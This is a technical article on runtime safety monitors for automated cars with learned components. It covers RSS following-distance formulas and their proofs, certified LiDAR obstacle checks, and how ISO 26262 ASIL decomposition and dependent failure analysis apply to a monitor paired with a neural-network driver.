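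The rule about not hitting anyone from behind has the simplest formula. Imagine one car following another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. To survive this, the rear car needs a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero, if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
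- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the strongest acceleration the rear car may apply during the response time.
- b_min is the deceleration the rear car must at least achieve afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 36.75 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 22 metres.

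If the gap falls below this value, RSS requires the rear car to make a *proper response*. During the response time, the car may still accelerate at up to a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not start moving while the gap is too short.

The proof is an induction over time. A car that starts from a safe gap cannot hit the car in front unless the gap first shrinks to the safe minimum. That minimum is just long enough for the response time and the braking that follows. The car therefore either restores the gap or stops before contact, and the same argument applies to the next stretch of driving.

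This is convenient for a monitor because it needs only the current speeds and gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the method, describes the central step as replacing the question of future safety with a condition that a program can check now, and adds that this is impossible without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

With several cars nearby, the monitor can work out the acceleration limit that each one imposes and apply the strictest. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that do not conflict with each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

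RSS has similar formulas for sideways distances and for oncoming traffic. If two cars approach each other in one lane at 20 m/s each, the safe gap with the values above is 94 metres, and both cars have to brake.

### One proof for every controller

RSS fits the Simplex arrangement, in which a simple controller stands by to replace a complicated one. In the design described in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the automated driver stays in control while the RSS condition holds. As soon as the condition fails, a decision module switches to the simple controller, which carries out the proper response. The module returns control to the automated driver only once the car meets the condition with some margin.

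Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule for following another car with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their model runs in a loop. If the gap is safe, each car picks any acceleration between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration, and the model leaves open how it picks. If the gap is too short, the rear car has to brake at b_min or harder. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion. Strauss and Mitsch proved that no sequence of choices leads to a collision by showing that every round preserves one property: if the rear car brakes at b_min and the front car at b_max, the rear car comes to rest behind the front car.

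Because the model allows every choice within the limits, the proof covers every controller that keeps to them. This includes a learned component that nobody has inspected, provided the supervisor enforces the limits on its commands and takes over when the gap becomes too short. The acceleration term in the formula lengthens the required gap to allow for a component that is still accelerating towards the car in front when the rule triggers. If engineers could rely on the component to hold its speed during that half second, a gap of about 18 metres would be enough instead of 22.

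The proof applies to a model of the cars, so Strauss and Mitsch also derive a runtime check with a method called ModelPlex. The check compares two successive measurements and tests whether the model allows the change between them. If a car on ice slows at 3 m/s² where the model requires at least 6, the check fails and engineers know that the proof no longer applies to this drive, but by then the car may be too close to stop.

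### The dispute over braking values

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 27 metres but has only 22. In the worst case it hits the front car at nearly 8 m/s (28 km/h), although it obeyed RSS throughout.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold in this case, and that the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. A higher b_max makes the assumption more likely to hold but the driving more timid. If b_max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows from 22 to 47 metres.

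Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, argue that the difficulty goes well beyond one parameter. The formulas require the state of both vehicles, the shape of the road and the conditions on it. These vary widely and the car can estimate them only roughly, so it is hard to guarantee safety and still let the car drive freely. Suppose a car's tyres may allow it to brake at 6 m/s² or only 3, while the car in front may manage 8 on better tyres. The rear car has to allow for the weaker braking and keep a distance of 59 metres instead of 22. That is a gap of about three seconds, and in dense traffic other drivers will keep pulling into it.

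Koopman and colleagues work with small slices of the operating conditions instead of propagating probability distributions through the equations. The remaining uncertainty is the probability that the actual road conditions fall inside the slice the car has selected.

The 2017 paper anticipates part of this criticism by proposing that regulators set the parameters to reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and for robotic and human drivers. This would help more with assigning blame than with preventing crashes. A regulator can rule that nobody has to expect braking above 8 m/s², but some cars will still brake harder. A separate value for ice also does not help a car that has not detected the ice.

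*Certified Control* raises a different objection, one also made against other path checks: RSS relies on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, proposing that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They calculate that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour. This figure depends on the subsystems failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted for separately written programs.

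### Stopping for a stationary obstacle

A monitor that does not use the learned component's list of objects needs its own way of detecting them, and its range limits how fast the car may drive. For a stationary obstacle, and a car that holds its speed during the response time, the RSS formula shrinks to

stopping distance = v ρ + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed and b the deceleration. Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds and the monitor reliably detects obstacles up to 60 metres away.

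| Road | Deceleration | Stopping distance at 20 m/s | Highest speed at which the car can stop within 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 43 m | 24 m/s |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 77 m | 17.5 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the guarantee therefore covers only the dry road. On the wet road, the monitor would detect the obstacle at 60 metres and brake as designed, but the car would still hit it at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

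To keep the guarantee on a wet road, the supervisor has to hold the car below about 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) before any obstacle appears. Emergency braking alone is not enough, so the learned component has to operate under a permanent speed limit. The supervisor also has to detect that the road is wet. If it relies on a neural network that processes camera images, the guarantee depends on machine learning again. If it always assumes a wet road, the car has to stay below that speed in dry weather too.

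### Objects that a laser scanner is certain to detect

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out which objects Depth Clustering, an existing LiDAR program that uses no learning, is certain to detect, and at what distance. A rotating LiDAR sends out a vertical column of laser beams, and the program goes through their returns from the lowest beam upwards, calculating the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. Two beams that hit the front of a van return from almost the same distance but different heights, so the slope between them is close to 90 degrees. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, which the analysis sets at 10 degrees, the program marks the point as part of an obstacle.

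When two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope first changes from zero to some angle on the way from the road to the object, and then from that angle to 90 degrees. One of the two changes is always at least 45 degrees, so the program cannot miss the object. If the object is so low that only one beam hits it, detection depends on the slope to that point. Bansal and colleagues can therefore calculate the lowest object that the program is certain to detect at each distance.

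For a scanner with 64 beams mounted about 2.2 metres above the road, the minimum height for detection stays below half a metre everywhere within the sensor's range of 75 metres. For a beam to hit it, the object must also be at least 17 centimetres wide at 75 metres, or about 7 centimetres wide at 30 metres. A standing adult exceeds both limits. A car that avoids all occupied areas will therefore avoid the adult, even if the program does not recognise the adult as a person.

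The guarantee holds under several conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface has to return a signal strong enough to record. Rain, fog, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- At least one beam has to hit the ground in front of the object. This excludes objects closer than 6.7 metres, for which the car needs additional sensors lower down.
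- The surface of the object has to be steeper than the threshold angle. The program can miss something shaped like a shallow ramp.

Rain violates two assumptions, because it lengthens the stopping distance and the scanner is no longer guaranteed to detect the obstacle. The limit of 17.5 m/s for wet roads is therefore proven only for roads that are still wet after the rain has stopped.

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from a public collection of recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the method and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found that the program had detected 7,402 well enough. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels larger than the real object and ten to a single vehicle that the program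 had split into several parts, which left no missed obstacles.

The result agrees with the proof, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent cases would be, because many of the cases show the same object in successive scans. The finding of zero misses also depends on the researchers' own judgement in 163 cases.

Neither the proof nor this test limits false interventions. The proof covers the step that separates the ground from obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (2022) notes about the same model that the proof does not cover the steps that reduce false detections or draw boundaries around individual objects. A monitor also needs the obstacles' speeds to decide which of them pose a risk. Bansal and colleagues recommend assuming a high speed where the monitor cannot measure it reliably, but this assumption makes unnecessary braking more likely.

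### A certificate from the learned component

*Certified Control* concludes that a monitor with its own perception cannot be at once easy to verify, free of needless interventions and sensitive to real dangers. In snowfall, for example, a simple monitor that reacts to every nearby reflection brakes for snowflakes, while one that waits until reflections fill a tenth of the view can miss a motorcycle. A filter that distinguishes snow from solid objects would help, but it would make the monitor complicated.

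Its solution uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller, which may contain learned components, does the filtering and hands the monitor a certificate with evidence that the road is free. For LiDAR this works as follows:

1. The controller removes the points it takes for snow and proposes to drive on. It sends the remaining points that fall within the lane ahead.
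2. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away.
3. It checks that the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other and from the bottom of the required area to the top.
4. It checks that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set width or height.

If any check fails, the supervisor intervenes. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled to it without hitting anything. An obstacle larger than the permitted gaps would have stopped at least one beam, and that beam's point would be too close. If the controller misclassifies the obstacle as snow and removes its points, this leaves a hole, so the fourth check fails. A bad filter can therefore cause a false intervention but cannot hide an obstacle above the size limit.

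The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. The developers proved by hand that the code carries out the checks correctly. They also proved the geometric step, that any stretch longer than the permitted gap must contain a point, and confirmed it for up to 100 points with the automatic prover Z3.

The practical test used a car at one-tenth scale. Confetti dropped in front of the car represented snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate as long as the road behind the confetti was clear. Plastic cables represented fallen branches. When the controller was altered so that it wrongly filtered them out, the monitor rejected the certificate. These trials show that the method can work, but they do not give an error rate.

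The proof also assumes that the points are genuine. In the full design, the LiDAR signs each point so that the controller cannot invent or alter any. The test car did not have this protection, so the guarantee does not hold for every controller, because a faulty one could send made-up points. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points took about 1.4 milliseconds, which suggests that the protection would add little delay.

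Some weaknesses remain even with signatures. A tall but very thin object can fit between the points. A paper bag leaves the same hole as a rock of equal size, so the car stops for both. The car also stops on a clear road if a bug prevents the controller from producing a good certificate. *Certified Control* also assumes a controller whose decisions engineers can justify step by step, and contrasts this with a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering.

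### Ruling out false interventions

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević address needless interventions in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. In their doer/checker design, a *commander* plans the path and a monitor separately calculates the free space on the road. A checker passes the path to the actuators only if it lies entirely within that free space. Because the monitor is simpler, it may draw a wider box around a parked car than the commander does, and the checker then rejects the commander's close but safe path past the car.

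Their remedy is to send the monitor's free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that both have marked as free. Any path within that area will pass the check. A faulty monitor cannot make the commander's path unsafe in this way, because using the overlap can only shrink the area in which the commander plans.

The proof uses *k-induction*, a generalised form of induction. To show that a property always holds, a program first verifies it for every state the system can reach in fewer than k steps. It then verifies that if the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds in the next. The property here is that the real system gives the same output as an ideal one that never fails, if the commander works correctly and the monitor is not faulty. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and a standard laptop checks the proof in seconds.

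The proof leaves out several things that matter in a car:

- It does not cover dangers that the monitor misses, which Mehmed and colleagues explicitly exclude.
- It assumes that the commander and the monitor fail independently and never both at once, so it does not cover common-cause failures.
- It contains no real sensor processing or path planning, only placeholders for them.
- It assumes that the two free spaces always leave room for a path if both channels work correctly.

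The design removes disagreement between the channels, which is only one cause of needless braking. If the monitor's LiDAR detects steam from a manhole as a solid object, the commander is sent the information that the road there is not free, and it brakes or steers around the steam. The checker never intervenes, so a count of false interventions would not include this needless braking or steering.

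### Hazards that a collision monitor cannot address

All these proofs assume the measurements are correct. If the rear car in the RSS example measures the speed of the front car as 20 m/s when it is really 15, it keeps a distance of 22 metres but needs 33. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. Bansal and colleagues allow the program to overestimate a distance by up to 10 centimetres plus 5%, so a reading of 60 metres may mean a true distance of only about 57. Such allowances don't help if a sensor returns nothing or a shared fault shifts every reading.

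The proof also does not cover objects below the height limit, which can include bricks and low kerbstones. Lowering the limit would make the monitor react to more harmless things, such as leaves and rubbish. Holes in the road are not covered either, because the proof's definition of an object excludes them.

Braking does not protect a car that another vehicle hits from the side or from behind, and it comes too late if a pedestrian steps out closer than the stopping distance. RSS tries to address some of these cases by requiring a car to be cautious where the view is limited and to swerve if it can do so without causing another crash. To check whether a swerve would cause another crash, a monitor has to detect what is happening in the next lane, which requires much more perception than measuring the distance ahead.

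A car can also break traffic rules without coming close to anything. If the learned component drives through a red light at an empty junction, a monitor that only detects obstacles will not intervene. By the time a crossing car appears, it may be too late to stop. RSS has rules for right of way, but to apply them at traffic lights, a monitor needs data on which signal is showing.

The same is true of lane markings, whose meaning is a social convention rather than a physical fact. *Certified Control* includes a certificate for them, in which the monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, this check caught several errors but failed where the paint had faded or other cars covered the lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production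 car. The developers consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the one for LiDAR.

The last gap is unnecessary braking by the learned component. In Strauss and Mitsch's model, a car with a safe gap may brake at any rate up to b_max, with or without a reason. A network that brakes hard for a shadow on the motorway therefore obeys the rule, and RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping enough distance. A supervisor whose only fallback action is braking cannot correct this error. To veto the braking safely, it would need evidence that the road ahead is clear and will stay clear, and none of these monitors can rule out that someone is about to step onto the road.

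### What "any controller" does and does not cover

If its assumptions hold, a proof like Strauss and Mitsch's shows that the monitor covers all the errors the proof addresses, whichever learned component is driving. A manufacturer can therefore replace the network without repeating the proof, and does not need to collect the network's typical errors to support this part of the claim. This is consistent with Popov and Strigini's result that coverage is a property of the monitor and the learned component together.

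The share of errors that fall inside the assumptions still depends on the learned component. If the LiDAR guarantee does not hold in rain and 40% of the network's errors occur in rain, the proof covers at most 60% of those errors, however rarely it rains. If nothing else prevents the rest from causing harm, the manufacturer can allow at most 2.5 times as many errors as it could without a monitor.

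The manufacturer can recover some of this credit by excluding rain from the operational design domain. The car then has to detect rain and stop driving before the LiDAR becomes unreliable. If the rain detector misses one shower in ten, the car keeps driving through those showers, where the proof does not apply and its network makes the most errors.

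## What safety standards allow, and how independence is examined

ISO 26262 grades how rigorously engineers must develop each part of a car, and adding a monitor can lower the grade required for the learned component. A lower grade saves development effort, but it does not permit the component to make more errors.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Engineers determine the ASIL by rating a hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, for how often the situation arises) and controllability (C0 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into an ASIL. Only S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, and lowering any one of them by one class gives ASIL C. If a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a city, the injuries may be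 fatal (S3), the situation is common (E4) and nobody in the car is ready to brake (C3). The requirement to brake for pedestrians is therefore ASIL D.

*ASIL decomposition*, set out in part 9 of ISO 26262, lets engineers replace this requirement with two requirements for two separate elements. They can choose between three splits, in which the letter in brackets records the original grade:

| Split | What it means for a learned component with a monitor |
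|---|---|
| C(D) + A(D) | The monitor meets ASIL C and the learned component ASIL A |
| B(D) + B(D) | Both meet ASIL B |
| D(D) + QM(D) | The monitor meets ASIL D, and ordinary quality management is enough for the learned component |

The last split suits a trained network best. Even the lower ASIL grades rely on methods such as code review and testing against detailed requirements, and Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that these methods work badly for machine learning. The standard also generally advises giving the higher grade to the simpler component, which is usually the monitor.

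The split is valid only if each of the two resulting requirements satisfies the original by itself. A monitor with known gaps therefore cannot take over the whole requirement. Suppose a LiDAR monitor reliably brakes for stationary obstacles taller than half a metre on dry roads. Engineers can split the requirement to brake for such obstacles into D(D) and QM(D). They cannot split the requirement to stop at red lights this way, because the monitor does not detect red lights. Unless another element covers them, the learned component has to meet that requirement at its full grade.

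Decomposition also does not help with braking that the monitor triggers without cause. Abbaspour and colleagues list some kinds of unwanted deceleration under ASIL D and some kinds of unintended braking under ASIL C. If the monitor can override the learned component and nothing can override the monitor, the monitor alone has to meet these requirements. Its developers must then show, at a high ASIL, both that it brakes when needed and that it does not brake without cause.

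### Why a lower grade does not allow more errors

ISO 26262 gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, but this covers only random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out transistor. Decomposition does not change the figure. For software, the grade determines how engineers specify, review and test the program, and QM(D) relaxes these requirements.

Functional insufficiencies fall under ISO 21448 instead. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, warn that developers often mistakenly exempt QM components from its analysis. In their example, a driver-assistance function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but its perception system places it on the motorway, so the car offers the function. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

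Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448, developers must still assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. The case for this assessment is even stronger for a QM(D) component, because its low grade comes from having a monitor, while the hazard itself is still in the highest class for both severity and controllability.

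Functional insufficiencies also undermine an assumption behind the ASIL table. As Törngren and colleagues point out, ISO 26262 treats faults as independent of the driving situation. A computer may crash while the car waits at a traffic light or while a pedestrian steps out, so it makes sense to rate exposure separately. But a network that misses pedestrians in dark clothes fails only when such a pedestrian is present, so the error occurs in the same situation that makes it dangerous.

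Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer that wants to allow more errors has to set a limit for the remaining risk and show that the car stays below it. A common principle is that the new function must be at least as safe as what it replaces. Abbaspour and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre as an example of a limit, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 50 km/h. A monitor can help the car meet this limit, but only as far as the manufacturer has evidence of the monitor's coverage.

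### Standards for artificial intelligence

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements both standards for functions that use artificial intelligence. In the final draft, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), clause 9 covers how to derive safety requirements, and clause 10 covers the choice of AI technologies, architecture and development measures. Hawkins's guide for the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), lists the main duties.

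Developers must trace each requirement they derive to a safety requirement of the wider system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of insufficiencies. They must also justify why the requirements are adequate. If the AI system does not fully meet them, or meets them only in some conditions, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the wider system. That team should learn from these reports when a monitor is needed. If tests show that a network fails in fog, for example, the team can add a fog detector, add another sensor or exclude fog from the operational design domain.

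Clause 10 requires developers to choose measures sufficient to reduce the risk from AI errors, and to argue that the combination they choose is effective. None of the duties Hawkins lists specifies how much coverage a monitor needs or how many errors it justifies. A manufacturer cannot look up the credit for a monitor in a table the way it can look up an ASIL split.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety in all industries, covers non-AI safety functions as a separate topic. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists three uses within the report's scope: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A conventional braking monitor for a learned driver is an example of the second. As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes methods and risk factors but contains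 no binding requirements. Its committee planned to continue it as a technical specification, which can contain such requirements, and began work on it as ISO/IEC TS 22440.

In Europe and Japan, authorities approve cars under UN regulations rather than ISO standards. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, aimed to adopt a regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026. Its approach relies heavily on a *safety case*, the manufacturer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe.

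### From missed stop signs to 95% of frames

Hawkins works through a simplified example of how a requirement on the car becomes a number for a learned component. A camera-based detector has to recognise stop signs, and the derivation takes four steps:

1. A safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to pass, which gives the permitted probability of missing one sign.
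3. They work out how far away the car must recognise a sign to stop comfortably, and in how many camera images, or frames, the detector has to report it.
4. The result is that the detector must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.

Hawkins does not give figures for the first three steps, so these are invented. Suppose the car passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one. It travels at 15 m/s, responds within half a second and brakes gently at 3 m/s², so it needs 45 metres to stop. If detection starts 80 metres from the sign, the car has 35 metres in which to detect it. At 20 frames per second, this gives the detector about 46 frames. The car accepts a sign if the detector reports it in at least half of them.

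If the detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of missing more than half of the 46 frames is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the car would practically never miss a sign. But a detector also meets the 95% requirement if it detects 19 of every 20 signs in all frames and the twentieth in none, perhaps because a branch covers part of it. The car then misses 25 signs per 1,000 miles, 25 times as many as permitted. The 95% figure is useful only together with evidence of how the misses cluster on individual signs.

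The same difficulty arises in a requirement that Abbaspour and colleagues propose for detecting whether a car is within its permitted area. The detector must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs per second, a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 wrong outputs in that time. The two limits are compatible only if a long run of wrong outputs counts as one error.

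A second channel, such as a map of known stop signs combined with satellite positioning, might make up for clustered misses. A LiDAR braking monitor would not help, because a stop sign beside the road is not an obstacle. If the detector misses 25 signs per 1,000 miles, the map channel has to stop the car at 96% of them to reduce the total to one. If the requirement on the detector were relaxed from 95% of frames to 90%, again with fully clustered misses, the map channel would have to stop the car at 98% of the missed signs.

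The manufacturer would need several kinds of evidence for this:

- **Misses per sign.** Testers have to record how many signs the detector misses for so long that the car would not stop, because a percentage of frames does not reveal this.
- **Coverage of those signs.** To demonstrate 98% with 95% confidence, the map channel must stop the car at 149 different signs that the detector missed, without a single failure. At 50 misses per 1,000 miles, the testers can collect these in about 3,000 miles. This is affordable only because the errors are so frequent.
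- **Shared difficulties.** A temporary sign at roadworks is probably missing from the map and may also look unfamiliar to the detector. Tests on permanent signs alone would overestimate coverage.
- **Unnecessary stops.** If the map still contains a sign that the authorities have removed, the car will stop there every time. Hawkins sets a separate requirement for false detections because they can cause rear-end collisions.

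Hawkins then translates the requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so a detector can miss more signs and keep the same score if it makes fewer false detections. Hawkins requires developers to justify the claim that the threshold meets all the original requirements, and they would need the same justification for a lower threshold with a second channel.

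The conditions of the test also limit the claim. In Hawkins's example, the selected network keeps its score of 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. In thicker fog, the vehicle team needs another solution, such as restricting where and when the car may drive.

### Looking for causes that defeat both channels

Engineers must show that the two channels in any ASIL split are sufficiently independent. Suppose a learned planner drives with cameras, and a separate monitor brakes when LiDAR or radar detects an obstacle in the path. The channels use different sensors but still share much of the car, so engineers use a dependent failure analysis to examine everything the channels have in common.

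Water in a plug that supplies both channels is an example of a common cause. *Interference* starts in one channel and spreads to the other, as when the planner sends so much data over a shared network that the monitor's brake command arrives late. ISO 26262 calls this a cascading failure. Engineers can often stop interference by putting a barrier between the channels, but a barrier does not protect the channels from a common cause.

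The table gives possible failures in shared equipment, with illustrative numbers:

| Shared part | What can go wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor surfaces | Spray from a lorry covers the cameras and the LiDAR | Use radar as well, and slow down when a sensor is dirty |
| Wheel-speed sensors | They report 15 m/s instead of 20, so the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 26 metres instead of 43 | Compare the reading with the speed at which LiDAR sees fixed objects approach |
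| Power supply | The brake pump draws so much current that both computers restart | Give the monitor its own battery |
| Computer | The chip overheats and stops both programs, or the planner uses computing time that the monitor needs | Use separate computers, or reserve time and memory for the monitor |
| Clock | A jump of 0.1 seconds between two LiDAR scans makes an obstacle approaching at 20 m/s appear to approach at 10 | Check the clock against a second one |

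Separate computers can still fail from a common cause. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the flight controls of the Airbus A320, which use two types of computer with different processors. On one flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type stopped, because a batch of them contained a part that could not withstand the heat. The computers of the other type took over. A car with two identical computers in the same compartment would not have this protection.

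**Calibration.** Workshops have to measure the exact direction each sensor points. If a workshop aligns the camera and LiDAR with the same target, and the target is one degree off, both sensors will place an obstacle 60 metres away about a metre too far to one side. A pedestrian at the edge of the car's path may then appear to be outside it. Comparing the sensors does not reveal the error because they agree. Engineers could use separate targets, or check while driving whether the measured positions of fixed objects match the car's movement.

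A monitor may use a map to distinguish a crash barrier in a bend from an obstacle on the road. If the monitor takes its position from the same localisation system as the planner, an error of two metres can affect both. The planner then steers towards the barrier, and the monitor ignores it because the map places it beside the road. Abbaspour and colleagues give a motorway example in which a monitor with the same wrong position would also confirm that the driver may take their hands off the wheel. They recommend checking the position with satellite navigation, cameras and radar.

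**Design assumptions.** If the specification for both channels states that the car can always brake at 6 m/s², neither will keep enough distance on ice. Using different sensors and programmers does not help, because both teams have correctly implemented the same wrong number. Assumptions about behaviour can be just as dangerous. The software of the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 was designed on the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crossings. Ashmore and colleagues also describe a Boeing aircraft project in which separate teams were supposed to write different versions of the flight-control software, but had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence.

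**Test scenarios.** Engineers often test the planner and the monitor on the same collection of scenes. If the collection contains no overturned lorry, both can pass every test even though the planner may never have learned to recognise one and the monitor's filter removes its radar reflection as a stationary object, which the monitor's developers may not notice. A separate team could look for scenes missing from the collection, starting with the monitor's filters and thresholds instead of the planner's known errors.

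Such a scene can exist even if it has not appeared during long service. In 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The pilots had to brake manually and stopped about nine metres before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had previously completed more than 8.7 million flights without a problem of this kind.

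**Arbiter and brakes.** The arbiter chooses between the two channels. If it gets stuck on the planner's command, the monitor cannot brake even when it detects an obstacle. Both channels also share the brakes. Törngren and colleagues assume that engineers can make most of this shared equipment fault-tolerant, except against problems such as a flat tyre. Both channels need the arbiter and brakes, so engineers have to develop these parts to the full grade of the original requirement and provide backups. Any remaining failures add to the crash rate in full, however good the monitor's coverage is.

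### Interference through the monitor's own inputs

Törngren and colleagues give the supervisor its own sensors but also let the main channel send it status reports, detected objects and the planned path. The planned path lets the supervisor check whether the car follows it. The object list is riskier because, if the supervisor uses it to decide which LiDAR returns to ignore, both channels may miss a pedestrian whom the network mistakes for a shadow.

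Engineers can reduce this risk by letting information from the learned component trigger the supervisor's braking but never prevent it. The supervisor takes over if the component reports an error, and still relies on its own measurements if the component reports normal operation. However, the supervisor can then no longer use the component's better perception of the scene to avoid false interventions.

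In this design, the main channel can also check the supervisor, using a regular signal that the supervisor sends while it is running. If the signal stops, the main channel brings the car to a safe state. Without this signal, a supervisor that had stopped would go unnoticed until the learned component made a hazardous error. The signal does not reveal faults such as a misaligned LiDAR, because the supervisor keeps running and sending it.

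### What a dependent failure analysis can miss

Heavy snow can stop the camera from detecting the road and the LiDAR from detecting obstacles without damaging either sensor, so an analysis limited to faults will miss it. Analysts therefore also have to include the weather, light and traffic conditions that ISO 21448 calls *triggering conditions*, and test both channels in each.

Törngren and colleagues make the supervisor responsible for detecting hardware faults and programming errors in the main channel. They list its responsibility for the main channel's performance limits as a question for further research, because a simpler and more defensive perception system would help with some errors but cause new ones through false alarms. They name neither channel as able to detect common-cause faults while driving, so these faults can only be addressed by precautions during design.

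There is also no agreed way to turn the analysis into a number. Ashmore and colleagues found no established method for measuring how well a design protects against common failures of software, so they propose a grid that rates each precaution as having significant, moderate or no particular benefit against each type of failure. They stress that the ratings are subjective. The formulas of Littlewood and Rushby need a rate for failures in shared parts, but a dependent failure analysis usually produces only a list of causes and countermeasures, so someone still has to estimate how often the remaining causes will occur.

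Because of this uncertainty, the A320's developers did not use the differences between its programs to justify less strict development. They wrote all the software to the strictest level of the time and treated the differences as an extra precaution. A manufacturer that chooses D(D) and QM(D) relies more on independence, because it lowers the requirements for one channel on the grounds that the other is independent of it. If the analysis has missed a shared cause of failure, the learned component's lower grade provides less protection.

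### The argument for a monitor

An *assurance case* shows how the evidence supports a claim about a system. The best-known kind is the safety case. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues at the British consultancy Adelard break down the case for a learned sensor with a monitor into smaller claims. These are that the sensor performs well enough, that the monitor's guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted range, and that the recovery action then brings it back. What they call a side claim is that these parts together have the safety property the whole system needs.

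The side claim is the difficult one. Even if the planner rarely makes hazardous errors, the monitor's program is correct, and the brakes work, the manufacturer still has to show that the monitor averts enough of this planner's errors. It also has to show that shared parts and false interventions add little to the crash rate. Without this evidence, the diagram of the case can look complete even though its most important step is an assumption.

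Before designing the guards in detail, engineers should ask whether they can find a permitted range that is safe, leaves the system useful and is easier to verify than the learned component. They should also ask whether a guard can detect in time that the system is leaving this range. Both answers may be yes for a speed limit, but with oncoming traffic on a narrow road, a safe range may leave the car unable to drive at all.

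Bloomfield and colleagues then have reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. They collected examples in workshops with outside experts, including these:

- A guard sometimes takes too long. Engineers can simplify it or add an alert when it struggles to keep up.
- The sensor and the guard find the same situations difficult. Engineers can use different types of input and separate computers, or accept some dependence and include it in the calculation.
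- Tests do not cover the whole permitted range. Engineers can run more tests or restrict where the system operates.
- The guard has missed a danger. Engineers can improve it, or test further to learn where its limits are.

Bloomfield and colleagues allow engineers to argue that a guard is reliable instead of correct. This is more lenient than Littlewood and Rushby's rule, under which a single failure is enough to reject the claim that a monitor is perfect. It is also more realistic for driving, but engineers then need evidence of the guard's coverage.

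A doubt stays in the case until someone answers it, so reviewers can find gaps more easily. Researchers have not yet settled how much confidence remains after several partial answers, and in practice reviewers often just judge a claim to be adequate. The templates therefore show the reasoning but do not calculate how much credit to give.

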